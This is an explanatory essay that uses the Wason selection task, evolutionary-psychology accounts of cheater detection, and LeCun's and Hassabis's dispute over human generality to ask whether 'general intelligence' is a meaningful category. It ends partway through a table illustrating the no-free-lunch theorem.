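# Is general intelligence a meaningful category? The argument from human failures on equivalent problems

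## The argument, the selection task and four meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to think and learn well across many kinds of problem. Humans are the usual example, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which criticizes the common picture of machines progressing from narrow skills to general and then superhuman intelligence, calls them "the textbook example". Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use human abilities as the standard a machine has to reach. If humans lack general intelligence, those definitions need another basis, and the phrase may not refer to anything real.

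One argument that humans lack general intelligence starts with the selection task, a logic puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Most people fail the puzzle when it is about letters and numbers but solve it when it is about under-age drinking, even though the two versions have the same logical form and the same answer.

### One puzzle in two versions

An experimenter lays four cards on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. The experimenter states a rule: if the letter on a card is D, then the number on it is 3. The participant has to pick exactly the cards that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of all four.

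The correct answer is to turn over the D and the 7, because only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The D might have another number on its back, and the 7 might have a D. The F does not need turning, because the rule applies only to cards with a D. People tend to overlook the 7 and are tempted to turn the 3, but the 3 fits the rule whatever letter is on its back.

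*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) sets the second version in a Boston bar. A bouncer will lose the job for failing to enforce the law that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. Four cards represent four customers, with the customer's drink on one side and age on the other. The visible sides show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Here most people correctly choose to check the age of the beer drinker and the drink of the 16-year-old. The cola drinker's age and the 25-year-old's drink don't matter, because neither could break the law.

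| Part of the rule | Card version | Bar version | Could the hidden side reveal a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | D | beer | Yes: a number other than 3; an age of 20 or less |
| not-P | F | cola | No |
| Q | 3 | 25 | No |
| not-Q | 7 | 16 | Yes: a D; a beer |

Problems that match in this way are isomorphic, meaning that their elements and permitted steps correspond one to one, so a solution to one gives a solution to the other. If beer replaces D, cola replaces F, 25 replaces 3 and 16 replaces 7, then "turn the D and the 7" becomes "turn the beer and the 16".

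The reasoning is the same whether the cards show letters or drinks. A rule of the form "if P then Q" is broken only when P is true and Q is false, so only a card showing P or not-Q can reveal a violation. Cosmides and Tooby (1992), in *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange*, point out that P and not-Q is therefore the logically correct choice for every rule of this form. Choosing the not-Q card takes an extra step, because it requires seeing that "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P". Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, illustrate this step with Tower Bridge. Someone standing on the bridge must be in London, so someone who is not in London cannot be on the bridge. They write that even young students grasp the logic in concrete cases like this one.

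The two rules do differ in that the card rule is descriptive and the drinking rule is deontic. A descriptive rule makes a claim about how things are, which can be true or false. A deontic rule lays down what people must or may do, so a 16-year-old drinking a beer breaks the law without making it false. Some psychologists think this difference makes the two versions different problems, and that the puzzle is therefore no evidence about how people treat isomorphic ones.

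### What people choose

Wason was interested in the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should test a hypothesis by looking for evidence against it. According to Cosmides and Tooby, he expected people to be good at this, but they were not. Bruckmaier and colleagues report his early results for a version with the cards A, K, 4 and 7 and the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only five of 128 students gave the right answer, A and 7. The most popular choice was A and 4 (P and Q), with 46%, and another 33% chose A alone (P), so nearly four in five correctly chose the A but left out the 7. When Wason tried to explain the mistake, students who had turned over the 7 and found an A on its back still maintained that there had been no need to choose it.

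People scored slightly higher in later experiments, but still did poorly. Cosmides and Tooby reviewed 25 years of research and put the share of correct answers below 25% for rules about unfamiliar relations.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox, psychologists at the University of Florida, asked people to imagine themselves as police officers looking for under-age drinkers in a bar. Three quarters of them solved the puzzle, according to the magazine Nautilus. Cosmides and Tooby give about the same rate for the drinking rule. Psychologists call the gap between the two versions a content effect, a difference in performance on problems of the same form that is caused by their subject matter. Realistic content does not always produce one. Earlier researchers had raised scores with rules about travel and postage, but Griggs and Cox could not repeat those results with American subjects, according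 to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) made the broadest count, pooling 228 experiments in *The Wason Selection Task*. They sorted the experiments by whether the rule was abstract, such as the one about letters and numbers; everyday, such as one about which transport people take to which destination; or deontic, such as the drinking law.

| Selection | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Deontic rules (80) |
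|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| P and Q | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| P, Q and not-Q | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| P and not-Q (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These are shares of the four most common selections, not of all answers, because many experimenters published only those four. Four cards allow 16 selections, counting the choice of no card, and omitting the other twelve can change the shares. In an experiment by Stahl and colleagues, which Ragni and colleagues report in full, 138 of the 351 participants (39%) made one of those twelve selections. The 20 people who chose P and not-Q were 9% of those who made one of the four most common selections, but only 6% of all participants.

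The real success rates must therefore be lower than the table's wherever people gave other answers. But even a large correction would not close the gap between abstract and deontic rules. If 39% of the answers to deontic rules also fell outside the four, about 39% of all answers to those rules would still be correct, twice the highest rate possible for abstract rules.

### The argument step by step

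Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence would treat isomorphic problems alike: if it could solve one, it could solve the other.
2. Humans do not treat isomorphic problems alike.
3. So humans do not have general intelligence.
4. Humans were the only agreed example of general intelligence.
5. So the category is empty, or it fits only hypothetical systems.

Premise 2 is about individual minds, but success rates are averages over groups. Suppose that 75% of a population can solve the bar version and 25% the card version. At most 25% can solve both, so at least 50% solve the bar version but fail the card version. In general, the share of people who solve only the bar version is at least the difference between the two rates. The content effect therefore cannot arise in a population where each person solves either both versions or neither. A minority does solve both,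 and this pair of problems gives no reason to deny that those people are general. Extending premise 2 to them requires another pair of equivalent problems of which they solve only one.

Premise 1 is harder to assess. It seems obviously true of a calculator, which adds apples and planets equally well because it receives only the numbers. People receive the whole problem, including its subject matter, and have to extract the form themselves. Recognizing that two problems have the same form is a separate task, and a person may fail at it despite having every ability needed to solve both problems. Whether that person's intelligence counts as general depends on how one defines "general".

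Premise 4 is well supported as a description of how people talk. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature everywhere treats human intelligence as the model of generality, and they cite two groups of researchers, Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues, who regard it as the only example. Goldfeder and colleagues accept step 3, but they argue for it from tasks such as chess, which humans do badly by any standard other than a human one, rather than from Wason's selection task.

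Step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps. If humans, the only agreed example, are not general, then general intelligence has no known example. Some other animal or machine might still qualify, and the category could be meaningful even if nothing did. Physicists know exactly what "frictionless surface" means, for instance, though they have never found one. Getting from "humans are not general" to "general intelligence is an empty idea" requires a separate reason to think that nothing could meet the standard, or that a standard nothing meets is useless.

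### Four meanings of the term

Much of the disagreement over the first premise comes from the word "general", which writers use in at least four senses.

**Content-independence** is the ability to reason equally well whatever the problem is about. Formal logic is the model for it. The rules of the propositional calculus, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not", lead from true premises only to true conclusions, whatever the premises are about. Cosmides recounts that early researchers on reasoning assumed people think by such rules. Cosmides and Tooby add that psychologists treated reasoning as the clearest case of a general-purpose process. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that much of the mind consists of specialised modules, made an exception for reasoning.

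In this sense, premise 1 is close to a definition, and the selection task is direct evidence against human generality. At most, a defender can argue, as several psychologists have, that the underlying procedures are general and that uneven experience explains the uneven results. Even then, performance still depends on content.

**Breadth of learning** is the ability to learn a very wide variety of domains that were not built in. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this sense in his essay *General intelligence*. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky's main comparison is with chimpanzees, which learn far fewer domains than people do. He grants that humans are "not perfectly general", since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively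 the simpler task.

A content effect is compatible with a broad ability to learn. Someone can fail the card puzzle on sight and still be able to learn logic, just as someone who cannot read Greek may be able to learn it. The argument needs a further premise, either that a broad learner would already apply what it knows evenly or that people who fail the puzzle cannot learn to solve it. The second premise looks doubtful. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, reproduces the abstract of a later version of the meta-analysis, which reports that people who repeated the task with feedback switched from choosing cards that fit the hypothesis to cards that could refute it.

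**The general factor**, or g, is a statistical quantity. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he introduced g as a single factor that summarises those positive correlations. Yudkowsky's essay cites Spearman's data, in which pupils' marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, while French correlated at 0.88 with a central score drawn from all the tests.

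This factor describes differences between people, while the content effect is a difference between problems, so one can vary without the other. If everyone scored exactly 50 points lower on a set of abstract puzzles than on a set of concrete ones, the content effect would be very large, but both sets would rank people identically and the scores would correlate perfectly. The argument would count against g only if people who did well on one kind of content did not tend to do well on another. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) studied this question separately, giving 112 people 70 selection tasks with concrete settings and measuring how much of the variation in their results general intelligence accounted for.

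**Universality**, the most demanding of the four meanings, is performing or learning well across all computable tasks, meaning those that some computer program could carry out. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every computable environment. Humans would do badly on such a measure. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) chosen at random. A reader replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict it either.

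The selection task adds very little to that case. Failure on one small puzzle does show that humans do not perform perfectly over all computable tasks, but the random Turing machine shows this far more plainly. The failure by itself proves nothing against the version of universality that concerns learning, which is about what a mind could master with enough time, memory and data. To argue against that version, a critic needs the further premise that real limits on those resources count against generality.

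These uses of the term lead to five views of general intelligence. Cosmides and Tooby hold that the human mind contains many specialised abilities, each of which evolved for a problem our ancestors faced, and they cite the selection task as evidence. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, argues that no finite mind is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the brain can in principle learn anything computable. For Yudkowsky, generality is breadth of learning, and humans have much more of it than any other animal. Psychologists in Spearman's tradition identify general intelligence with whatever mental tests have in common. François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a given range of tasks, relative to what it already knows, and he calls human intelligence general only "in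 a limited sense".

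## The view that the mind is a set of specialised abilities

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, think people do badly with the card rule and well with the drinking rule because the human mind has no single ability to reason about "if". On their account, the drinking rule, unlike the card rule, triggers a mechanism that evolved to catch cheats. They therefore agree that human reasoning depends on content. But they also think people can solve an enormous range of problems, and attribute much of that range to the mind's large number of specialised mechanisms.

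### Why evolution would favour specialists

A mental process is domain-specific if it works on only one kind of content or problem, and domain-general if it works on many. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, argue that natural selection should have produced a great many domain-specific processes. Our ancestors faced recurring families of problems, such as avoiding predators, finding food and choosing mates. Certain things are reliably true within each family, and a method that assumes them can be far quicker than one that has to work everywhere. The method may give useless answers outside that family, but this does little harm if other problems don't trigger it.

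Cosmides and Tooby use the desert ant as an example in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. After wandering in search of food over ground with few landmarks, the ant walks home in a straight line, because its nervous system has combined the directions and distances of the outward journey. This calculation works very well for getting home but doesn't help the ant choose what to eat.

General methods also run into combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Someone choosing among ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible plans to compare. Without prior information about which plans matter, a reasoner has to search for the good ones, and an animal that has just seen a lion has little time to search.

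These arguments make it likely that a specialist will beat a generalist at a recurring problem. They are less informative about problems that don't recur. Cosmides and colleagues accept that the mind also contains "a few domain-general devices", so the disagreement is over how much of human thought those devices explain. Cosmides and Tooby attribute a very large share to specialised programs, listing circuits for friendship, incest avoidance, coalitions, number, aggression and "hundreds of other functions". This view is often called massive modularity, because specialised mechanisms of this sort are known as modules.

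### What a cheater detector has to compute

Cosmides and Tooby tested the idea on social exchange, in which each side provides a benefit on condition that the other does something in return. They start from a result in game theory, explained in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015). Suppose every member of a population helps others unconditionally. An individual that accepts help and never returns it benefits without giving anything up, so it leaves more offspring, and over the generations its descendants replace the helpers. Individuals that help only those who reciprocate can avoid being replaced by such cheats, but only if they can identify them.

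Their social contract theory specifies what a mind must compute to take part in exchange on these terms. A social contract is a rule of the form "if you accept this benefit from me, you must meet my requirement". A cheater is someone who deliberately takes the benefit without meeting the requirement.

The third condition follows from the detector's purpose, which is to identify people who are not worth dealing with again. A partner who once forgot to pay may be reliable, but one who never meant to pay will probably do the same next time. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010), in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, suggest that reciprocal helping between unrelated animals is so rare because it is difficult to sort partners by their intentions.

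The propositional calculus represents only whether P and Q are true, not benefits, requirements or intentions. An experimenter can therefore vary these without changing a rule's logical form, and see whether people's choices change.

### When cheaters and logic call for different cards

Cosmides's 1989 experiments tested whether the content effect arises because people know about drinking laws but have never thought about letters and numbers on cards. She used rules that her subjects could not have met before, such as one that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Some subjects read a story in which cassava root was a benefit and the tattoo was the condition for having it, while others read one in which the rule only described how things were. According to Cosmides and Tooby, more than 70% chose P and not-Q when the rule was a social contract, and fewer than 25% when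 it was a description. Students also did no better with the drinking-age law, which they knew well and regularly broke, than with the rule about cassava and tattoos.

Cosmides then switched the two halves of the rule. For example, the offer "If I give you $50, then give me your watch" can also be put as "If you give me your watch, then I'll give you $50". The deal and the potential cheats stay the same, but each card's logical label changes.

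| Card | Label under the standard rule | Label under the switched rule | Could it reveal a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| took the $50 | P | Q | Yes |
| did not take the $50 | not-P | not-Q | No |
| gave the watch | Q | P | No |
| did not give the watch | not-Q | not-P | Yes |

The logically correct cards are P and not-Q in both cases. Under the switched rule, choosing them means checking people who gave up their watches and people who received no money, who are more likely to be victims than cheats. About 70% of Cosmides's subjects chose Q and not-P for switched social contracts, which is logically wrong but would catch cheats. Almost nobody chose those cards when the same rule was presented as a description.

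Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug got a similar reversal in 1992 without changing the rule. The rule was that an employee who gets a pension must have worked for the firm for over ten years. Subjects who took the employer's perspective checked employees with pensions and employees with less than ten years' service (P and not-Q). Those who took the employee's perspective checked long-serving employees and people without pensions (Q and not-P), because to an employee, cheating means that the firm withholds a pension someone has earned.

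In the bar problem, the logically correct answer is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The results suggest that people may reach this answer by a procedure that would give a logically wrong answer if the rule were reworded. If so, they are not solving the problem with a logical ability that they fail to apply to letters and numbers.

### A cheater detector or a broader schema

In 1985 the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people reason with something narrower than logic but broader than a cheater detector. Parents, schools and employers are forever telling people what they may do and on what condition. Cheng and Holyoak suggested that ordinary learning turns these encounters into a permission schema, one of several "pragmatic reasoning schemas" that cover a type of situation. It consists of four rules:

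1. Anyone who takes the action must satisfy the precondition.
2. Anyone who does not take the action need not satisfy it.
3. Anyone who satisfies the precondition may take the action.
4. Anyone who does not satisfy it must not take the action.

In the bar, people following the first rule check the beer drinker, and those following the fourth check the 16-year-old. The schema also works for switched contracts. "If you give me your watch, then I'll give you $50" has the form of the third rule. Once listeners recognise it as a permission, they can use the first and fourth rules to check the people who took the money and those who kept their watches. So although switched rules are strong evidence against formal logic, they don't favour a cheater detector over a permission schema.

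The theories make different predictions about permission rules that give nobody a benefit. A permission schema should work as well on these rules as on any others, but a mechanism for detecting cheaters should not help, because there would be no cheating to detect. Cosmides and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which each person saw a single problem and every rule was a permission.

The first experiment used an invented law made by tribal elders that anyone going out at night must tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. For other subjects, the law applied to staying home or taking out the garbage, neither of which students regard as a treat. The second experiment was about a department store clerk who checks paperwork. In the third, only residents of Dover City, who paid high taxes for their excellent school, were allowed places there. The subject supervised four volunteers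 who assigned the places, and the reason for suspecting them differed between versions of the story.

| What the subject had to check | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| *Red rock:* people going out at night | 80% |
| *Red rock:* people staying home | 52% |
| *Red rock:* people taking out the garbage | 44% |
| *Store:* sales over $30 need a manager's approval | 72% |
| *Store:* blue inventory forms need a manager's signature | 48% |
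| *Store:* blue inventory forms go in the metal bin | 32% |
| *School:* mothers who might cheat for their own children | 68% |
| *School:* angry volunteers who might break the rule to cause chaos | 45% |
| *School:* absent-minded volunteers who might make mistakes | 27% |

The fourth experiment, with about 350 people, separated three features of the school story: whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they would benefit, and whether they could easily do it. To make cheating hard, some versions replaced the children's names with code numbers. With all three features, 64% of subjects chose correctly. The rate fell to 46% with two and 26% with one, and removing the last feature made no further difference.

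These results contradict Cheng and Holyoak's theory as they stated it. Replacing "going out" with "staying home" lowered the share of correct answers by 28 percentage points, although both are permissions. A weaker version of the theory might still hold, because the rules about staying home and garbage produced 52% and 44% correct answers, well above the 5% to 30% that Cosmides and colleagues give for descriptive rules. People may have some general sensitivity to permissions that a benefit then strengthens. The groups in the first two experiments were small, at 25 people per rule. The drop from 72% to 48% in the store is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one counts differences in the predicted direction alone; otherwise the probability of a gap that large by chance is about 8%.

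The effect of intention is harder for a permission schema to explain, since the school rule and the cards stayed the same. But the effect may have an explanation that does not involve cheating. A mother who wants a place for her child will make errors in one direction only, while an absent-minded volunteer might just as easily send a Dover child to the wrong school. Subjects who worried about both kinds of error had a reason to turn over extra cards, and the scoring would have counted their answers as wrong.

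Cheng and Holyoak also hold that people learn their schemas, and a cheater detector might be learned too. Cosmides and Tooby reply with evidence from children and from other cultures. Paul Harris and María Núñez told young children stories such as one about Carol, who may ride her bicycle only if she wears an apron, and asked them to point to which of four pictures showed Carol being naughty. Three-year-olds were right 72% to 83% of the time. With descriptive rules, three- and four-year-olds found the violation only 40% of the time. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, chose the cards that could reveal a cheat as reliably as Harvard students did, although they live far from any market economy.

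This makes it unlikely that people acquire the skill from commerce or schooling. They could still learn it in some other way, because three-year-olds everywhere have already heard many rules about what they must do to get what they want. Cosmides and Tooby answer that people also hear many descriptive claims and permission rules that involve no benefit, and never become good at checking those. An explanation based on learning would have to show why experience teaches people to check rules about getting a benefit but not these other kinds of statement.

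### A patient, and a test under mental load

If one mechanism handles all deontic rules (rules about what people must do), damage to it should impair reasoning about all of them. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, tested this by comparing a patient's reasoning about social contracts with reasoning about precautions, which are rules such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". Both kinds are deontic, and healthy people find them equally easy. Cosmides and Tooby believe precautions have a separate specialised mechanism, which detects danger rather than cheating.

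The patient, R.M., had damaged both sides of his brain in a bicycle accident in 1974. The injury affected the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and cut off the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, from much of its input. His IQ was in the normal range. On the precautions he scored 70%, against an average of 71% for 37 healthy people. On the social contracts he scored 38.9%, while the healthy group averaged 69.8%. Two other patients with extensive damage in overlapping areas showed no such gap. One scored 85% on precautions and 83% on contracts, and the other made no mistakes on either. R.M.'s family reported that he did not notice when people were taking advantage of him.

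The result is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all deontic rules, but it comes from one man's answers to 18 social contract problems, seven of which he solved. Stone and colleagues acknowledged that a patient with the opposite pattern, good at contracts and bad at precautions, would make the case much stronger. Brain imaging gives some independent support. Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, found that social exchange problems engaged areas people use to infer what others are thinking, and that precaution problems did not.

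One might also expect a dedicated mechanism to need little mental effort. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys tested this in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013), using Cosmides's own unfamiliar problems. In their main experiment, 281 students read the story, and half then had to remember a pattern of four dots in a grid while choosing their cards. Remembering the dots lowered scores on the descriptive rule but did not change scores on the social contract. Similarly, in a study of 191 teenagers, the older ones did better on the descriptive rule but not on the social contract.

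Van Lier and colleagues also gave people a short test of their ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. Scores on this test correlated with performance on the descriptive rule (0.38) but not significantly with performance on the contract (0.16). This part of the study is weak because, with about 55 people in each group, the two correlations are not reliably different. Kaufman and colleagues, who gave each person many problems instead of one, found that general intelligence predicts reasoning even about content that would have been familiar to our ancestors.

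The evidence on mental load is also mixed. In an earlier experiment by Margaret McKinnon and Morris Moscovitch, a second task did impair performance on a social contract problem. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the second task began before people had read the story, so it may have prevented them from understanding the story. They also warn that an automatic process need not be a module. For example, reading is automatic in practised adults, although humans did not evolve to read.

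Their main experiment also contains evidence for a general process. Remembering dots made people worse at testing the descriptive rule, even though the memory task had nothing to do with rules. The two tasks must draw on a common resource, and a resource used for both spatial memory and reasoning about rules is domain-general by any ordinary definition. The experiment therefore supports the view that the mind has a specialised ability for social exchange and a more general process for problems that no specialised ability handles.

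### From one mechanism to the whole mind

In *A cheater-detection module?*, the anthropologist Scott Atran grants that the evolutionary arguments for a module that detects cheats are plausible, but maintains that the selection task provides no direct evidence for even this one specialised ability. Several theories explain the gap in performance between descriptive and deontic versions of the task without mentioning cheats, and some of them attribute it to a difference in logic between the versions.

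Cosmides and Tooby reply that their case no longer depends on comparing deontic rules with descriptive ones. The rules about the red rock, the inventory forms and precautions are all deontic, and people treat them differently from social contracts. Some of their evidence comes from other methods, such as the stories about Carol and her apron. In bargaining games, players are twice as likely to punish someone who clearly intended to cheat as a novice who may have made a mistake.

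The reply is partly persuasive. People are especially good at checking rules when someone might be taking an unearned benefit on purpose, and neither formal logic nor a general schema for permissions predicts how much their performance depends on benefit and intention. It is less certain that natural selection produced a mechanism for this purpose. Van Lier and colleagues cite experiments in which people solved tasks with descriptive rules or failed tasks with social contracts, so the boundary between the two kinds of task is less sharp than the theory implies.

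Even if a cheater detector were firmly established, it would be only one mechanism, and massive modularity requires hundreds. Cosmides and Tooby chose reasoning as a hard test. They argued that if even reasoning depended on specialised mechanisms, such mechanisms were probably common throughout the mind. That is a fair reason to look for more of them, but each one needs its own evidence. The experiments on cheating don't show how people learn chemistry or play chess. Cosmides and Tooby say they are "agnostic" about whether the mind also contains content-blind rules of logic that are sometimes dormant.

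Cosmides and Tooby explain how specialised abilities could add up to a broad mind by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, as an ant does when it navigates or a rice cooker does when it detects that the rice is done. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by exploiting conditions that may be temporary or peculiar to one place. They think humans have both, but that dedicated programs are responsible for most of what people think and do.

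Cosmides and Tooby propose that a mind can improvise by having many dedicated programs and combining what they produce. More programs let it solve more kinds of problem, but combining their outputs is risky because information that holds in one situation may be false in the next. Someone who learns that a river is safe to cross in August, for example, should not assume that rivers are always safe to cross. Cosmides and Tooby therefore suggest that the mind also has a "scope syntax", a set of adaptations that regulate how temporary or local information interacts with other information. They present this as a possible solution, and describe the evolution of improvisational intelligence as a profound puzzle.

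The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald think general mechanisms could have evolved more directly. Our ancestors also met problems that earlier generations had not, and abilities specialised for past problems are little help with those. An animal that could find new ways to reach old goals, such as food and safety, would have had an advantage whenever conditions changed. Satoshi Kanazawa combines the two positions by suggesting that general intelligence is itself a specialised adaptation for dealing with novelty. Cosmides and Tooby answer such proposals by arguing that an all-purpose problem-solver is very hard to build and very hard for selection to produce, though they do not claim it is impossible.

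Cosmides and Tooby's scope syntax is hard to classify. It would have to manage information about rivers, people and tools alike, which makes it domain-general in its reach even if it evolved for the single job of keeping local truths from being applied where they don't hold. On this point, Cosmides and Tooby are closer to their critics than the phrase "massive modularity" suggests. Both sides think people can solve problems that evolution never prepared them for, so both allow for generality as breadth of learning, but they disagree about the mechanisms behind it.

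## The view that no finite mind is general

Cosmides and Tooby think the mind's specialised mechanisms together give it a very broad range of abilities. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that range is narrow. He said so in December 2025 in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people think they are general, "but it's simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out the case at length and answered Hassabis.

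The two men disagree about whether human intelligence is general. But Fortune (2026), reporting from the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, said both considered the language models of the time far from human-level intelligence.

### Chess, walking and echolocation

People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can already do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. Or they may mean that a human can specialise in any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both claims.

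Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox against the claim about ordinary adults. The paradox is that computers struggle with some tasks people find easy, such as walking, but have much less trouble with some that people find hard, such as chess. They attribute this mismatch to natural selection, arguing that walking feels easy because our ancestors' survival depended on it, not because it is simple. And an ordinary adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven.

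Goldfeder and colleagues dispute the claim that humans can specialise in anything, citing Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. He represents the peak of human adaptation to chess, yet he is much weaker than programs that are not particularly difficult to write. According to LeCun, good chess requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and human brains lack the speed and memory to do it. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and add that many animals far outdo humans at tasks such as echolocation.

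These examples show that humans are not the best at everything, which hardly anyone disputes. Fast Company (2025) notes the common objection that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a calculator. Chess is even some evidence of human breadth. Humans did not evolve to play it, but children can learn the rules in an afternoon, and a few become professionals. Hassabis finds it remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Moravec's paradox shows at most that people find some tasks easier than others, which Yudkowsky already grants.

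Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people cannot adapt "at a high level" to many tasks that had no evolutionary importance. This is consistent with people learning chess, but the strength of the argument depends on how high the level is. If the standard is the best performance of any animal or machine, humans also fail at tasks that evolution did prepare them for, such as running, because cheetahs are faster. Failure by that standard therefore doesn't distinguish the tasks humans evolved for from other tasks.

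### The charge of circularity

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that their opponents reason in a circle by defining generality as what humans can do and then presenting humans as the model of it.

This is a good objection to definitions that mention humans. If "general" means "able to do whatever humans can do", then humans are general by definition, and calling them general adds no information. But the objection doesn't apply to definitions based on content-independence or breadth of learning. Those don't mention humans, so whether humans meet them is a question of fact.

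LeCun thinks people fall into this circular reasoning because they are general over all the problems they can imagine, and cannot imagine the others. In an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he gives the example of a gas. Physicists describe a gas with a few quantities such as pressure, volume and temperature, but a complete description would include the position and momentum of every molecule. The molecules might be moving in some highly structured way that humans cannot perceive.

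Such blind spots are hard to test for, because any example a person gives is a problem someone has thought of. But people can often identify problems they cannot solve. They know they cannot track every molecule in a gas, and they discovered that bats echolocate even though humans cannot hear most of the calls. LeCun's strongest evidence for problems beyond human reach is a counting argument that does not describe any of them.

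### Counting the possible problems

A device that takes n yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer can receive 2^n different input patterns. A function assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions.

Suppose that b bits are enough to describe everything about the device that affects its answers, including whatever it has learned. There are 2^b descriptions of that length, and each one determines a single function. The device can therefore compute at most 2^b functions, regardless of how it is trained.

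With ten inputs, there are 2^10 = 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^308. A device described by 100 bits can compute at most 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is roughly one function in 10^278.

A device with 1,024 bits of adjustable memory could compute any of these functions by storing the answer to each pattern in a table. So a finite device can be perfectly general over ten inputs. But each additional input doubles the size of the table. With 50 inputs the table has about 1.1 quadrillion entries, and with 300 it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

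In the older interview, LeCun applied the argument to sight. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either active or inactive, one eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions of those patterns. (The transcript mistakenly gives the first figure as the number of functions.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, so LeCun calls humans "ridiculously specialized". Even a brain that took a quadrillion bits to describe could not compute every function of 50 inputs, let alone a million.

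The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to every finite object, and nearly all the functions it counts are of no interest to anyone. A typical one has no pattern, so the only way to specify it is to list its answers one by one. With a million inputs, the list would be too long for anyone to state the problem. The count also can't be used to tell a broad mind from a narrow one, because a honeybee, a human and a computer the size of the Moon would all realise practically none of the possible functions.

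LeCun also offers a thought experiment that doesn't rely on counting. Suppose someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres into a fixed random order. The brain still receives all the information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to others nearby. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

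Normal and shuffled vision are isomorphic problems, because reversing the shuffle turns a solution of one into a solution of the other. If LeCun is right, the brain solves the normal problem much better than the shuffled one, which would be the same kind of failure as the content effect in the selection task. However, this is a prediction rather than a result, and LeCun predicts only that the child would see less well, not that it would learn nothing.

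### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. They cite the version about optimisation, the search for the best of many options. The version about learning, which David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute published in the 1990s, is more relevant to minds. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents it in a simple form.

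Take a finite set of inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1. A learning algorithm receives the labels of some inputs and predicts the others. Its error is the share of these predictions that are wrong. According to the theorem, if every possible labelling of the inputs counts equally, the average error of every learning algorithm is exactly 1/2.

An example with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. Each input has one of two labels, so there are eight possible labellings. An algorithm learns the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. The table compares an algorithm that always predicts that C has the same label as B with one that always predicts that C has the opposite label.

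| A | B | C | Predicts that C matches B | Predicts that C differs from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
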